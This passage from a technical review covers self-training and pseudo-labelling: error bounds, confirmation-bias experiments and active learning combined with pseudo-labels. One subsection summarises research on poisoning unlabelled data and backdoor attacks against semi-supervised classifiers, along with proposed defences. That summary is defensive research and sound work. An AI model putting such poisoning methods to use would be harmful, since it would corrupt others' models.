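For some data the loss does grow exponentially. Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of shifts in which it can double every two steps, up to 50%, even with unlimited unlabelled data. But the same algorithm does much better under other assumptions. If the data don't shift at all, an initial loss of α₀ grows to at most α₀(T + 1) after T rounds, so ten rounds could raise it from 1% to no more than 11%. If each class is a single spherical cluster, the shifts are small and the first classifier is close to the best one, self-training with unlimited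 unlabelled data finds the best classifier at every step.

Their experiments show how far a worst-case bound can be from an actual result. One used handwritten digits that rotate by 3 degrees at each of 20 steps. With 2,000 digits, a model that never adapted reached 28.3% accuracy on the final images, while one that labelled its own data at each step reached 93.1%. With a source loss of 1%, the formula would give a bound of about 21,000 after 20 steps, though the theorem doesn't strictly apply here because the experiment used a neural network and ten classes. On portraits of American high-school students taken between 1905 and 1973, self-training through the intermediate years raised accuracy in predicting gender in the latest photographs from 75% to 84%.

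The experiments also confirmed that training must push the student to change. On another version of the rotating digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 45.8% without regularisation, and to 44.1% with soft labels instead of hard ones. Gradually replacing upright digits with fully rotated ones didn't help either. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as when the model adapted directly to the target, because each rotated digit was still very different from the upright ones.

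### Tighter bounds

A bound that grows exponentially implies that fewer steps are always safer, yet experiments had found that a moderately large number of steps works better. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced it with one that only adds an amount at each step:

ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

ε₀ is the source error, T the number of steps, Δ the average distance between successive datasets and n the number of unlabelled examples per step. O hides constants, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. TΔ is the total distance the data shift, T/√n is the sampling error that builds up over the steps, and the last term shrinks as the model trains on more data. The formula implies a best number of steps. Wang, Li and Zhao found that on two sets of altered digits, a forestry dataset and the portraits, the target error first fell and then rose as they added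 steps.

The improvement comes partly from the labels used in the formal analysis. The student fits the teacher's raw numerical outputs, so with unlimited data it can reproduce the teacher exactly and adds no errors of its own. The bound also can't show that such training is useful, because a model that never adapts has a bound that is no worse. That bound, ε₀ + O(TΔ), follows from another result in the same paper, which limits how much any fixed classifier's error can change when the data shift. Yet in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, the adapted model was far more accurate than the fixed one, despite their similar upper bounds.

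*Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) trains each model to perform well not only on the observed data but also on a range of nearby distributions. The paper proves that this eliminates error propagation for a mixture of two Gaussian clusters and for a broader class of "expandable" distributions. As with the theorem on expansion, the guarantee holds only if the data have this structure.

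These bounds treat pseudo-label error as a consequence of the shift. Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, give it a separate term in each round. Their bound on the extra error in the target data has terms for the shift, the sample size and regularisation, and two more that depend on the threshold:

- the pseudo-label error εₖ, the error among the labels that round k accepts;
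- the coverage penalty, the cost of rejecting the other examples.

The threshold trades coverage against εₖ. The analysis supports the common practice of accepting the most confident predictions, up to a fixed percentage, which sets coverage directly while reducing εₖ.

Both terms grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds, under conditions that Heidarizadeh and colleagues call mild. A sum grows this way if, for example, round k adds 1/k of what the first round added. If the first round adds 1 percentage point, the total is about 2.9 points after ten rounds and about 5.2 after a hundred, compared with 10 and 100 if every round added 1 point.

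Keeping εₖ under control depends on assumptions about calibration or about how few examples lie near the boundary between classes. These assumptions can fail badly, since measured error rates among pseudo-labels above fixed confidence thresholds range from about 3% to over 50%. If they fail, the logarithmic growth isn't guaranteed, and the failure won't show up in the bound because εₖ is an input to it.

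### Few rounds or many

Two analyses from 2026 calculate the error of simple models itself, rather than a bound on it. Both take the limit in which the number of features and the number of examples grow together, so random variation between datasets disappears.

Takahashi (2026), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, studies a linear classifier on two round Gaussian clusters, one per class. The model trains once on labelled data. In each later round it labels a fresh batch of unlabelled examples, discards those with scores near zero and trains on the rest, with a penalty on large weights. The best settings depend on the number of rounds:

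- With few rounds, the model should train on confident, nearly hard labels and change a lot in each round. Selecting labels by confidence then helps considerably, especially if the first classifier is poor and the batches are large.
- With many rounds, it should use soft labels and a very small penalty, so that each round changes it only slightly. Selection then matters much less.

Small steps work because signal and noise grow at different rates. If the penalty is λ, each round adds signal in proportion to λ and noise variance in proportion to λ². Halving λ and doubling the number of rounds leaves the total signal the same and halves the noise. In the limit of very small steps, the squared cosine M of the angle between the classifier's direction and the best direction follows

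dM/dt = C·M·(1 − M)

where t is the number of rounds multiplied by λ. If C is positive, M rises to 1 from any starting value above zero. A first classifier with no information has M = 0 and stays there.

Many rounds of self-training don't always help. When the unlabelled batches were too small relative to the number of features, many rounds performed very badly. When one class was much larger than the other, self-training remained clearly worse than training on true labels, even with the best settings, because the classifier's constant term grew out of proportion to its weights. Takahashi nearly closes this gap by fixing the constant term at its initial value and moving gradually from soft labels to hard ones.

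Unlike the bounds, these formulas predict the error itself. Simulations with 8,192 features agreed with them, although the derivation uses the replica method, a technique from physics that includes a step without a rigorous proof. The predictions hold only for this model, whose two round clusters contain no subgroup like the white dogs that a classifier could consistently mistake. Takahashi also chose the penalty and the threshold to minimise the true error, so the results show how well self-training can do with ideal tuning. A project without a trusted test set can't tune them this way.

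### Removing noise and forgetting signal

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, study linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a set of features. Each round has fewer training examples than features. The first model trains on noisy labels. Each later model trains on fresh inputs that the previous model labelled.

When a round has fewer examples (n) than features (p), the new inputs span only n of the p dimensions. The new model keeps only the part of the old weights that lies in those dimensions. Noise is spread over all dimensions, so each round removes a fixed share of it. More of the true signal survives if it lies along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, because fresh inputs then capture most of it.

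Let r² be the strength of the signal, s the variance of the inputs along its direction (compared with 1 in all others), σ² the noise in the first labels and τ = p/n − 1. After t rounds the error is Bₜ + Vₜ, where

Bₜ = r²s·(1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1))²

Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁/(1 + τ) + τr²·s^(2t+1)/(s + τ)^(2t+2)

with V₀ = σ²/τ + τsr²/(s + τ)². B is the error from forgotten signal and V the error from noise. Suppose there are twice as many features as examples, so that τ = 1, and let s = 25, r² = 1 and σ² = 4. Each round then keeps 25/26 of the signal and roughly halves the noise error:

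| Rounds of self-training | Error from forgotten signal | Error from noise | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

The total falls for three rounds and then rises. If training continued indefinitely, the model would forget everything and predict zero for every input.

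Weak signals disappear first. After three rounds, the model in this example retains 85% of its signal, but it would retain only 20% along a direction with s = 2. A feature that marks a rare class is absent from most examples and therefore varies little across the data, so this kind of self-training is likely to erase it early.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a deep network. They trained it on 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, after replacing 40% of the labels with random ones, and then ran four rounds of self-training on fresh images. The error on clean test images fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds and then rose to 45.0%. With 80% of the labels corrupted, the error fell throughout the four rounds. The initial errors were random, and repeated training can remove errors of that kind.

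Wu and colleagues' model differs from active learning in two ways. Its later rounds contain no human labels, whereas an active-learning loop keeps its human labels and adds more, which should slow the forgetting. The model also assumes that the first labelled examples are a random sample. Wu and colleagues use those examples, rather than a separate test set, to estimate the error after each round and decide when to stop. If the examples were chosen by uncertainty sampling, this estimate could lead to stopping at the wrong round.

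## Laboratory experiments on repeated self-labelling

In theory, a model repeats its own errors unless something in training counteracts them. Researchers test this by running a self-training loop, changing one part of it and measuring how the errors change. In the experiments below, all the trusted labels are available from the start and nobody answers queries while the loop runs. Most of the data come from benchmarks, so the "unlabelled" examples do have true labels, which the researchers hide from the model and use only for scoring.

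### A network that fits its own errors

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network had true labels for 500 images in one version of the experiment and 4,000 in another. After ten epochs (passes through the data) on those images, it gave each remaining image a soft pseudo-label, with no confidence threshold. At the end of each later epoch, it replaced these labels with its newest predictions.

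A network changes little when it trains on its own soft labels, so the loss included a penalty on uncertain predictions. A second penalty, which assumes that the classes are the same size, kept the predictions spread evenly over the ten classes.

With 500 labels, this naive version got 52.4% of the validation images wrong. Training on the 500 labelled images alone gave a test error of 43.6%. The two runs differed in some settings, but the pseudo-labels probably increased the error. With 4,000 labels, the pseudo-labels clearly helped. The error was 11.4% with them and 19.3% without.

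Arazo and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency of a model trained on its own errors to grow surer of them. To track it, they took the images that the network got wrong in each epoch and averaged a measure of its certainty about them:

r = −(1/10) Σⱼ ln pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability the network gives to class j. The measure is 2.3 when the probability is spread evenly over ten classes, and about 6.1 when one class has 99% and the others share the rest evenly. The measure rose sharply during naive training.

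Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies. One, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images. A blend of 70% cat and 30% truck has the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck, so the network can't fit any single pseudo-label exactly and become certain of it. The other guarantees a minimum number of labelled images in each training batch. With 500 labels and batches of 100, an ordinary batch contains about one labelled image. They raised this to 16 by repeating the labelled images. The table shows the validation error, including results on CIFAR-100.

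| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

With 500 labels, each remedy alone left about a third of the images misclassified, and only the combination worked well. Increasing the number of labelled images per batch to 64 raised the error rate to 19.4%, perhaps because the network saw the same 500 images so often.

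The remedies were also sensitive to the choice of network and its settings. A Wide ResNet trained with both remedies on 500 labels had an error of 29.5%. Arazo and colleagues found that it fitted the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the true ones. Randomly switching off 10% of its units during training cut the error to 14.1%, but switching off 30% left it at 30.6%. A project with only 500 labels has few to spare for tuning this setting.

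### Separating the labeller from the learner

In naive self-labelling, the part of the network that produces the pseudo-labels also trains on them. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, split these roles between two heads. A head is the final part of a network, which turns image features into class scores. One head trains only on human labels and produces the pseudo-labels. The other trains only on the pseudo-labels and is discarded after training. Both heads use the same features, so the pseudo-labels still help the network learn useful ones.

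Chen and colleagues compared Debiased Self-Training with FixMatch, a widely used method in which the network labels a lightly altered copy of an image and, if its confidence exceeds a threshold, learns to give a heavily altered copy the same label. They used a network pretrained on ImageNet and gave it four labelled images for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels kept falling under FixMatch and ended below 60%, while under Debiased Self-Training it dipped, recovered and stayed above 70%.

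FixMatch raised average accuracy to 53.1%, from 48.2% for training on the 400 labels alone. But the gains went to classes that the network already recognised well. Some rose from 60% to 80%, while weaker classes fell from 15% to zero. FixMatch averaged 1.0% accuracy on the 20 worst classes, and after 5,000 training steps there was at least one class that the network never predicted. The separate head raised the average for the 20 worst classes to 28.5%.

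Which classes have low accuracy depends partly on luck. When Chen and colleagues drew a different set of four labelled images per class, the accuracy of the same class could change from very high to very low.

The full method has another component, which targets errors that come from having so few labels. A third head learns to agree with the human labels while disagreeing as much as possible with the current pseudo-labels. It represents the worst classifier that the human labels would still allow. Training then adjusts the shared features so that even this head makes few mistakes. To see what each part contributed, Chen and colleagues added them one at a time:

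| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-100, 400 labels |
|---|---|
| FixMatch | 53.1% |
| Two heads that label for each other | 53.4% |
| Separate head for learning, one layer | 58.2% |
| Separate head for learning, several layers | 60.6% |
| Separate head and worst-case head | 70.4% |

Having two heads label for each other barely helped, because each still learned from labels that might be wrong. The worst-case head helped more than separating the labelling head from the head trained on pseudo-labels. Even with that separation, wrong pseudo-labels can affect the labelling head through the shared features.

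A different kind of separation can make errors worse. Haliassos, Mira and Petridis (2026), in *Pay Attention to CTC*, studied a speech-recognition system with two output branches on a shared network. A teacher, which is a running average of the model in training, produces pseudo-labels for each branch separately. One branch writes its transcript one token at a time, so an early mistake can corrupt the rest, and the branch then trains on that transcript. The errors grew on long recordings, noisy audio and unfamiliar material. Haliassos and colleagues reduced them by also training this branch on transcripts from the other, more robust branch. This is compatible with the Debiased Self-Training result, because there the labelling head never learns from pseudo-labels, whereas each speech branch learned from its own.

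### Training time between rounds

In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) measured label quality after every round. Their model turns text into speech and needs labels for expression, either the emotion of a whole sentence or which words the speaker stresses. Recordings with such labels are scarce. The researchers kept the labels of 0.5% to 20% of the recordings and hid the other labels.

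The model first trains for 100 epochs on the labelled recordings. To label each remaining recording, the procedure freezes the model and starts from the average of all possible labels. It adjusts this average until the model reproduces the recording as well as it can, then picks the nearest possible label. Every recording gets a label, regardless of confidence. The model then continues training on all the recordings, and the next round replaces the pseudo-labels.

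Sanders and colleagues varied the length of training between rounds, using 3, 10 or 50 epochs. They scored the labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For stressed words, it combines the share of predicted stresses that are real with the share of real stresses that the model finds. With 1% of the stress data labelled, 50 epochs per round cut F1 from about 0.45 to about 0.24. On the emotion data, 50 epochs made the labels clearly worse than the starting model's at every amount of labelled data. They call this lasting fall in accuracy during self-training "collapse".

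Ten epochs gave the most reliable results. With 5% of the emotion data labelled, F1 rose from about 0.35 to over 0.45 in a single round. Three epochs sometimes did better in late rounds. The pattern fits Takahashi's analysis of linear classifiers, in which a loop with many rounds should change the model only slightly in each one.

Self-training helped only when the amount of labelled data was within a certain range. With 50 labelled emotion recordings, the pseudo-labels never improved, and with 20% of the data labelled, there was no room for improvement. Even at ten epochs per round, pseudo-label quality peaked, then levelled off or fell.

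Sanders and colleagues therefore picked the round with the best labels and trained a new model from scratch on them. When 5% of the emotion data was labelled, a separate emotion classifier reached an F1 of 0.50 on this model's speech, against 0.39 for a model trained on the starting model's labels. Listeners also preferred the new model's speech, but they had no clear preference when only 1% of the emotion data was labelled. Picking the best round required validation recordings with true labels, which a project short of labels may not have.

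### Labels assembled from easier problems

Some loops add harder examples in every round. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to add numbers of three to seven digits. They then ran eight rounds of self-labelling, increasing the maximum length by two digits each time, up to 23. In one version, the model labelled the long sums directly. In another, a program split each long sum into blocks, the model added the blocks, and the program joined the answers. For 1133 + 2244, the model adds 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, and the program joins 33 and 77 into 3377, which is correct.

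Joining the block sums gives a wrong answer when a carry crosses from one block to the next. For 1160 + 2245, the block sums are 33 and 105, which join to give 33105 instead of 3405. Shin and colleagues tested a filter that rejects a problem whenever any block after the first has a sum too long for its width, as 105 is for a two-digit block. The filter uses only the model's own block sums, not the true answer, so it can't catch a wrong block sum of acceptable length.

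After training, Shin and colleagues compared the labels with the true answers. They did the same for three other tasks: finding the longest run of repeated symbols in a string, finding a route through a grid of rooms, and writing a chain of shell commands. The table gives the accuracy of the new labels in the first and last rounds, and the final model's accuracy on test problems beyond its starting range.

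| Task | Source of labels | First round | Last round | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Whole problem | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Blocks, no filter | 38.0% | 3.2% | 33.5% |
| | Blocks, filter | above 96% | above 96% | 93.7% |
| Longest run | Whole problem | 87.1% | 54.9% | 75.9% |
| | Parts, no filter | 94.5% | 89.5% | 97.0% |
| | Parts, filter | above 96% | above 96% | 97.6% |
| Grid route | Whole problem | 0% | 0% | 0% |
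| | Parts | 99.1% | 93.8% | 80.9% |
| Shell commands | Whole problem | 7.9% | 0.5% | 11% or less |
| | Parts | 90.6% | 80.6% | 88.1% |

The joining rule caused most of the fall from 38.0% to 3.2%, though the fall looks like a model learning its own mistakes. In the first round 60.9% of the labels were wrong, and the rule would have produced 60.8% wrong labels even with perfect block sums. Longer sums have more block boundaries that a carry can cross. A carry crosses any one boundary in about half of random sums, so with five boundaries only about 3% of joined answers would be right.

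Label accuracy can also fall while the model improves. In the longest-run task, the accuracy of the model's direct labels fell from 87.1% to 54.9% as the strings grew longer, but its accuracy on long strings rose from 59.8% to 75.9%. Accuracy figures from different rounds are comparable only when the difficulty stays the same.

A filter's value depends on what it checks. In a further test, Shin and colleagues let the model label whole sums and discarded answers that were too short for the problem. After 16 rounds, the model could add numbers only one digit longer than before, because wrong sums of the right length passed the filter. For questions that take several steps to answer, the filters checked that each answer was short and appeared in the question or the supplied passages. In the first round, only 45% to 65% of the accepted labels were correct, depending on the size of the model.

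Filters also leave gaps in the training data. The addition filter rejects every problem with a carry between blocks, but the model still learned to solve such problems, probably because it had seen carries inside blocks. In the longest-run task, the filter rejects strings in which a run continues across the join, and the model did not learn to solve these. When such a run was three symbols longer than any run in either half, accuracy was close to zero. It was also close to zero without the filter, because the joining rule never produces the longer answer.

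The quality of the starting model also mattered. In the grid task, Shin and colleagues varied how long the model trained before the first round. A model that solved 99.4% of single rooms mislabelled 1.2% of two-room problems and 4.7% of 13-room problems. A model that solved 79.9% of single rooms mislabelled 38.1% of two-room problems and 77.1% of 13-room problems. After twelve rounds, the first model solved 80.9% of grids with 2 to 13 rooms, and the second solved 19.4%.

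These tasks are unusually well defined. The researchers supplied the rule for splitting each problem and, for addition, knew exactly where it would fail, so they could write a filter for those cases. Nobody can write such a filter for errors like white dogs labelled as cats.

### More unlabelled data, lower accuracy

*Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (Kulkarni, 2025) varied the size of the unlabelled pool. Its three-billion-parameter model predicts attributes such as colour or type of lock from an online shop's photographs. The model first trained on 627 attribute labels from a larger model, GPT-4o-mini. It then generated seven answers for each attribute of each unlabelled product, and the most frequent answer became the pseudo-label if it made up more than half of the seven. The model trained on the answers that matched the pseudo-label, then labelled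 the products again.

Before self-learning, the model was right on 75.1% of the 7,145 manually checked test attributes. Accuracy rose to 78.5% with 1,000 unlabelled products, but it was 75.5% with 2,000, 73.1% with 4,000 and 66% with 5,000. Kulkarni suggests that a small model writes very similar answers each time, so training on them concentrates its probability on a few outputs and reinforces its early mistakes.

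The same majority answers were far more useful in direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers to the same question and raises the probability of the one that matches the majority relative to the one that doesn't. Accuracy rose steadily with the size of the pool, to 85.7% with 5,000 products. Direct preference optimisation may have done better partly because it skips examples where all seven answers agree, since there is no minority answer to form a pair. Self-learning trains on these unanimous answers, including the wrong ones.

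Kulkarni reports only the accuracy of the trained model, not the share of wrong pseudo-labels in each round, so the explanation remains a conjecture. The results also come from one small model, and Kulkarni gives no measure of how much they would vary between runs.

### Restarting or continuing

Most of these loops keep training the same network. *Curriculum Labeling* (Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues, 2021) resets the network's weights before each round, so that a new network learns from the latest pseudo-labels. The method accepts a growing share of the most confident predictions rather than applying a fixed threshold, and continues until no unlabelled examples remain, according to *Revisiting Self-Training with Regularized Pseudo-Labeling for Tabular Data* (2023). Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues credit their results mainly to this gradual widening and the restarts. They also found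 the method more resilient when the pool contains images unlike the labelled ones.

Restarting discards what the weights absorbed from wrong labels, but those labels stay in the training set until the next labelling. The benefit therefore depends on the new network learning the correct pattern before it fits the wrong labels. Sanders and colleagues cite earlier findings that deep networks learn simple patterns first and memorise noise later, which favours a restart when the wrong labels are scattered. But if every white dog is labelled "cat", the error is itself a simple pattern, and a new network will probably learn it early.

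Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues restarted their network between rounds and reached 94.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Arazo and colleagues trained one network continuously, with mixup and a minimum number of labelled images per batch, and reached 94.0% with the same number of labels. The two groups used different networks, so the 0.9-point gap doesn't show how much restarting matters.

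The experiments of Chen and colleagues include a related comparison, between FixMatch, which labels with the network currently in training, and Noisy Student, which labels with the fixed network from the previous round. On CIFAR-100, Noisy Student was ahead in two of four settings and behind in the other two:

| Earlier training | Human labels | Noisy Student | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 400 | 52.8% | 53.1% |
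| With labels | 1,000 | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| Without labels | 400 | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Without labels | 1,000 | 65.8% | 64.2% |

Adding Debiased Self-Training raised the accuracy of both methods by 8 to 17 points in every setting. On these data, training the labelling head without pseudo-labels mattered much more than the age of the network that produced them.

*Pseudo-Labeled Auto-Curriculum Learning for Semi-Supervised Keypoint Localization* (2022) describes a method for finding landmark points in images that also controls which examples a network may label. The method splits the unlabelled pool into two fixed halves. In each round, the network starts from random weights, trains on one half and labels the other, and the halves then swap roles. The network therefore never labels images it has just trained on, so it can't simply repeat memorised labels. It can still carry a shared error from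 one half to the other.

In speech recognition, by contrast, the leading methods train one model continuously on labels from a very recent version of itself, as Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues report in *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start* (2022). These methods usually begin by training on human transcripts alone. Berrebbi and colleagues showed that a model can use pseudo-labels from the start if two measures keep training stable. The system stores pseudo-labels and decides which ones to keep based on how much they are changing. It also draws transcripts at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Random draws stop the model from training repeatedly on the same answer, the problem Kulkarni suspected in the product data.

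### Errors planted on purpose

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied errors that an attacker causes deliberately. Projects often collect unlabelled data from the internet, where anyone can post. Across three datasets and seven training methods, Carlini added specially made images to the unlabelled data so that the trained classifier would assign one particular image to a wrong class of the attacker's choice. It was enough for these images to make up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, or 50 in a pool of 50,000. Comparable attacks on labelled data, which leave every label correct, had needed about 1%.

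The attack works because self-labelling spreads labels from human-labelled examples to similar unlabelled ones, and from those to others like them. The unlabelled examples therefore help determine how far each class extends, and someone who controls a few of them can influence this without supplying any labels.

By Angluin and Laird's rule, random errors in 0.1% of the labels would reduce the data's value by only about 0.4%, but the planted errors are shared rather than random. An attack on one image also barely changes average accuracy, so an ordinary test set is unlikely to reveal it.

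More accurate training methods were significantly easier to attack. The best methods of the time had an error rate of about 5% on CIFAR-10, while older ones had error rates of at least 45%. The newer methods are more accurate because they can extend a few labels to a large pool of unlabelled examples, and the attack exploits this ability. Carlini concludes that better training methods are unlikely to solve the problem.

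Having people review all the unlabelled data would defeat the purpose of using it. Carlini instead proposed two defences that detect and remove planted examples. One monitors how the model's predictions develop during training, and in the experiments it separated the planted examples from the clean ones perfectly. Carlini still calls the defences a partial remedy.

Later work has examined backdoor attacks, which make a model misclassify any input containing a particular pattern while it classifies other inputs normally. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) reviews several attempts to carry them out through unlabelled data. One group found that a simple version rarely succeeded but a more elaborate one often did. Other attacks instead tamper with the labelled examples that most influence the labels the model infers for the rest of the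 pool.

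## Comparisons of active learning with and without pseudo-labels

In self-training alone, a wrong pseudo-label can survive for many rounds because nothing in the training data contradicts it. In active learning, people label new examples in every round, and one of these may be the mislabelled example, or one similar enough to it to change the model's prediction. Researchers test whether this happens by running active learning with and without pseudo-labels, using the same number of human labels, and comparing the accuracy of the resulting models. In the studies below, a program replaces the human annotator, usually by looking up the stored label of each selected example.

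### A loss that turns into a gain

Pseudo-labels can hurt active learning in early rounds and help in later ones. *Advances in Deep Active Learning and Synergies with Semi-Supervision* (Gilhuber, 2025) reports an experiment by Gilhuber and three co-authors that compared CEAL with ordinary active learning on CIFAR-10. Training started with 100 labelled images, and each round added 1,000 human labels. CEAL sends the images with the highest entropy to people, so the fairest comparison is with entropy queries and no pseudo-labels. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

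| Method | 2,000 human labels | 6,000 human labels | 10,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries, no pseudo-labels | 54.0% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| Entropy queries, no pseudo-labels | 54.3% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| CEAL | 43.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% |
| VERIPS, entropy queries | 55.7% | 76.9% | 79.9% |

On CIFAR-10, pseudo-labels lowered CEAL's accuracy by about 10 points at 2,000 human labels, made no difference at 6,000 and raised it by about 6 points at 10,000. The original CEAL experiments started with 10% of the training images labelled, which on CIFAR-10 would be 5,000 images, not far below the 6,000 at which pseudo-labels stopped lowering accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, pseudo-labels also lowered accuracy at first and later raised it. On handwritten digits, CEAL was still less accurate with pseudo-labels than without them after 1,500 human labels, at 84.5% against 91.1%.

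Gilhuber attributes the early loss to a "downward spiral" of confirmation bias, which starts because a network trained on few human labels assigns many wrong pseudo-labels.

Gilhuber et al. proposed VERIPS, which trains a second network on the human labels alone and discards a pseudo-label whenever the two networks predict different classes. Early in the loop their predictions often differ, so few pseudo-labels enter training. By the end, about 90% of CEAL's pseudo-labels were correct, compared with almost 95% for VERIPS. The confidence threshold also had little effect on VERIPS, while CEAL's accuracy fell when the threshold was too loose.

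The check can't catch a mistake that both networks make, and they may well share some, because they learn from the same human labels.

### Which examples people label

If early human labels matter so much, the rule that chooses them should matter too. Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023), in *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, tested this on three hard versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits:

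- In the imbalanced version, five of the ten digits are rare and together make up about a tenth of the pool.
- In the ambiguous version, 95% of the images come from a collection in which many shapes have questionable labels, and 5% are ordinary digits.
- In the repetitive version, each class consists mostly of near-copies from one small group of images, plus a single image from each of about 300 other groups.

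Gilhuber and colleagues trained a small network, starting with human labels for 20 randomly chosen images and ending with 250. They compared training on human labels alone, with plain pseudo-labelling at a threshold of 0.95, and with FixMatch, which also trains on altered copies of the images. They also compared several ways of choosing which images to label. Uncertainty queries pick the images with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. Coverage queries pick the image furthest from all labelled images in the network's internal features. The table gives accuracy on ordinary digits with 250 human labels, averaged over five runs.

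| Pool | Training | Random queries | Uncertainty queries | Coverage queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced | Human labels only | 68.9% | 82.5% | 79.2% |
| | Plain pseudo-labels | 74.3% | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| | FixMatch | 69.0% | 90.1% | 90.3% |
| Ambiguous | Human labels only | 82.3% | 80.5% | 83.8% |
| | Plain pseudo-labels | 75.9% | 70.9% | 84.0% |
| | FixMatch | 71.3% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| Repetitive | Human labels only | 67.8% | 70.0% | 87.6% |
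| | Plain pseudo-labels | 72.4% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| | FixMatch | 85.1% | 87.6% | 92.9% |

On the imbalanced pool, FixMatch with random queries did no better than training on human labels alone. Only about 25 of the 250 random labels fall on the five rare digits. FixMatch then accepted pseudo-labels mostly for the common digits, which made the rare ones an even smaller part of the training data. Gilhuber and colleagues measured how evenly the accepted pseudo-labels were spread over the classes, but they don't report how many were wrong.

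Coverage queries look for images unlike those already labelled, so they are more likely to reach the rare digits. A few human labels for a rare digit let the network recognise others like it in the rest of the pool, and FixMatch can then pseudo-label those correctly. This would explain why switching from random to coverage queries added 21 points with FixMatch and only 10 when the network trained on human labels alone.

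The same multiplication hurts the model on the ambiguous pool. Until people had labelled 200 images, over 40% of the pseudo-labels that FixMatch accepted were wrong. Part of that error rate is due to the ambiguity of the images. If a shape could be a 4 or a 9 and its stored label is 9, a pseudo-label of 4 counts as an error.

Uncertainty queries made the ambiguous case worse because a model can be uncertain about an image for two reasons. It may have trained on too few similar images, which a human label helps to fix, or the image may be unclear to anyone, and another label won't resolve that. The gap between the top two probabilities is small in both cases, so the rule used much of the labelling budget on unclear images with questionable labels. This lowered the network's score by 1.8 points when it trained on human labels alone and by 9.2 points with FixMatch, which spreads what the network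 learns from a questionable label to similar images.

Coverage queries recovered much of the loss on the ambiguous pool, but FixMatch still wasn't worth using there. FixMatch with coverage queries reached 78.2%, while human labels alone, chosen by the same rule, reached 83.8%.

On the repetitive pool, the pseudo-labels that FixMatch accepted were correct more often than on ordinary digits, but the trained network was less accurate because these pseudo-labels repeated what the network had already learned. Coverage queries raised the network's accuracy from 85.1% to 92.9% by finding the unusual images.

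With 50 human labels on the imbalanced pool, FixMatch reached 38.3% using uncertainty queries and 51.2% using random ones. With 250 labels, uncertainty queries did better. Early on, the network's confidence is a poor guide to which pseudo-labels to trust and which examples to have labelled.

Coverage queries can select images that the model labels wrongly with high confidence, which uncertainty queries rarely do. But they measure distance using the network's own features, so if the network places white dogs close to labelled white cats, the rule counts the dogs as covered and selects other images. Gilhuber and colleagues report how accuracy changed but not which wrong pseudo-labels the human labels overturned, so how often queries correct individual errors can only be inferred.

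### Gains from better starting points

Two other studies found that pseudo-labels could help from the first rounds. Both start with features pretrained on unlabelled data, and in each round both train a fresh model on human labels alone before making new pseudo-labels. Wrong pseudo-labels from one round can therefore affect the next round's training set only through the choice of queries.

Schröder and Heyer (2024), in *Self-Training for Sample-Efficient Active Learning for Text Classification...*, gave each classifier 130 human labels, 30 at the start and 10 in each of ten rounds. They tested four older ways of choosing pseudo-labels and a new one, HAST, which accepts a label if its probability is above 0.5 and a vote among the five texts most similar in content gives the same label. The table shows results for the classifier SetFit when people labelled the texts for which its top two classes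 had the closest probabilities. The scores are accuracy for the news and film review datasets, and F1 averaged over the classes for the other two.

| Pseudo-labels | News topics | Encyclopedia entries | Film reviews | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.973 | 0.872 | 0.691 |
| UST | 0.658 | 0.483 | 0.851 | 0.491 |
| VERIPS | 0.859 | 0.981 | 0.857 | 0.730 |
| NeST | 0.878 | 0.981 | 0.927 | 0.781 |
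| HAST | 0.886 | 0.984 | 0.882 | 0.773 |

HAST improved on human labels alone in all four cases. UST, which estimates confidence by repeating each prediction with random parts of the network switched off, did worse in all four and lost half its score on the encyclopedia entries. Schröder and Heyer counted the pseudo-labels but don't report how many were correct, so it is unclear why UST did worse.

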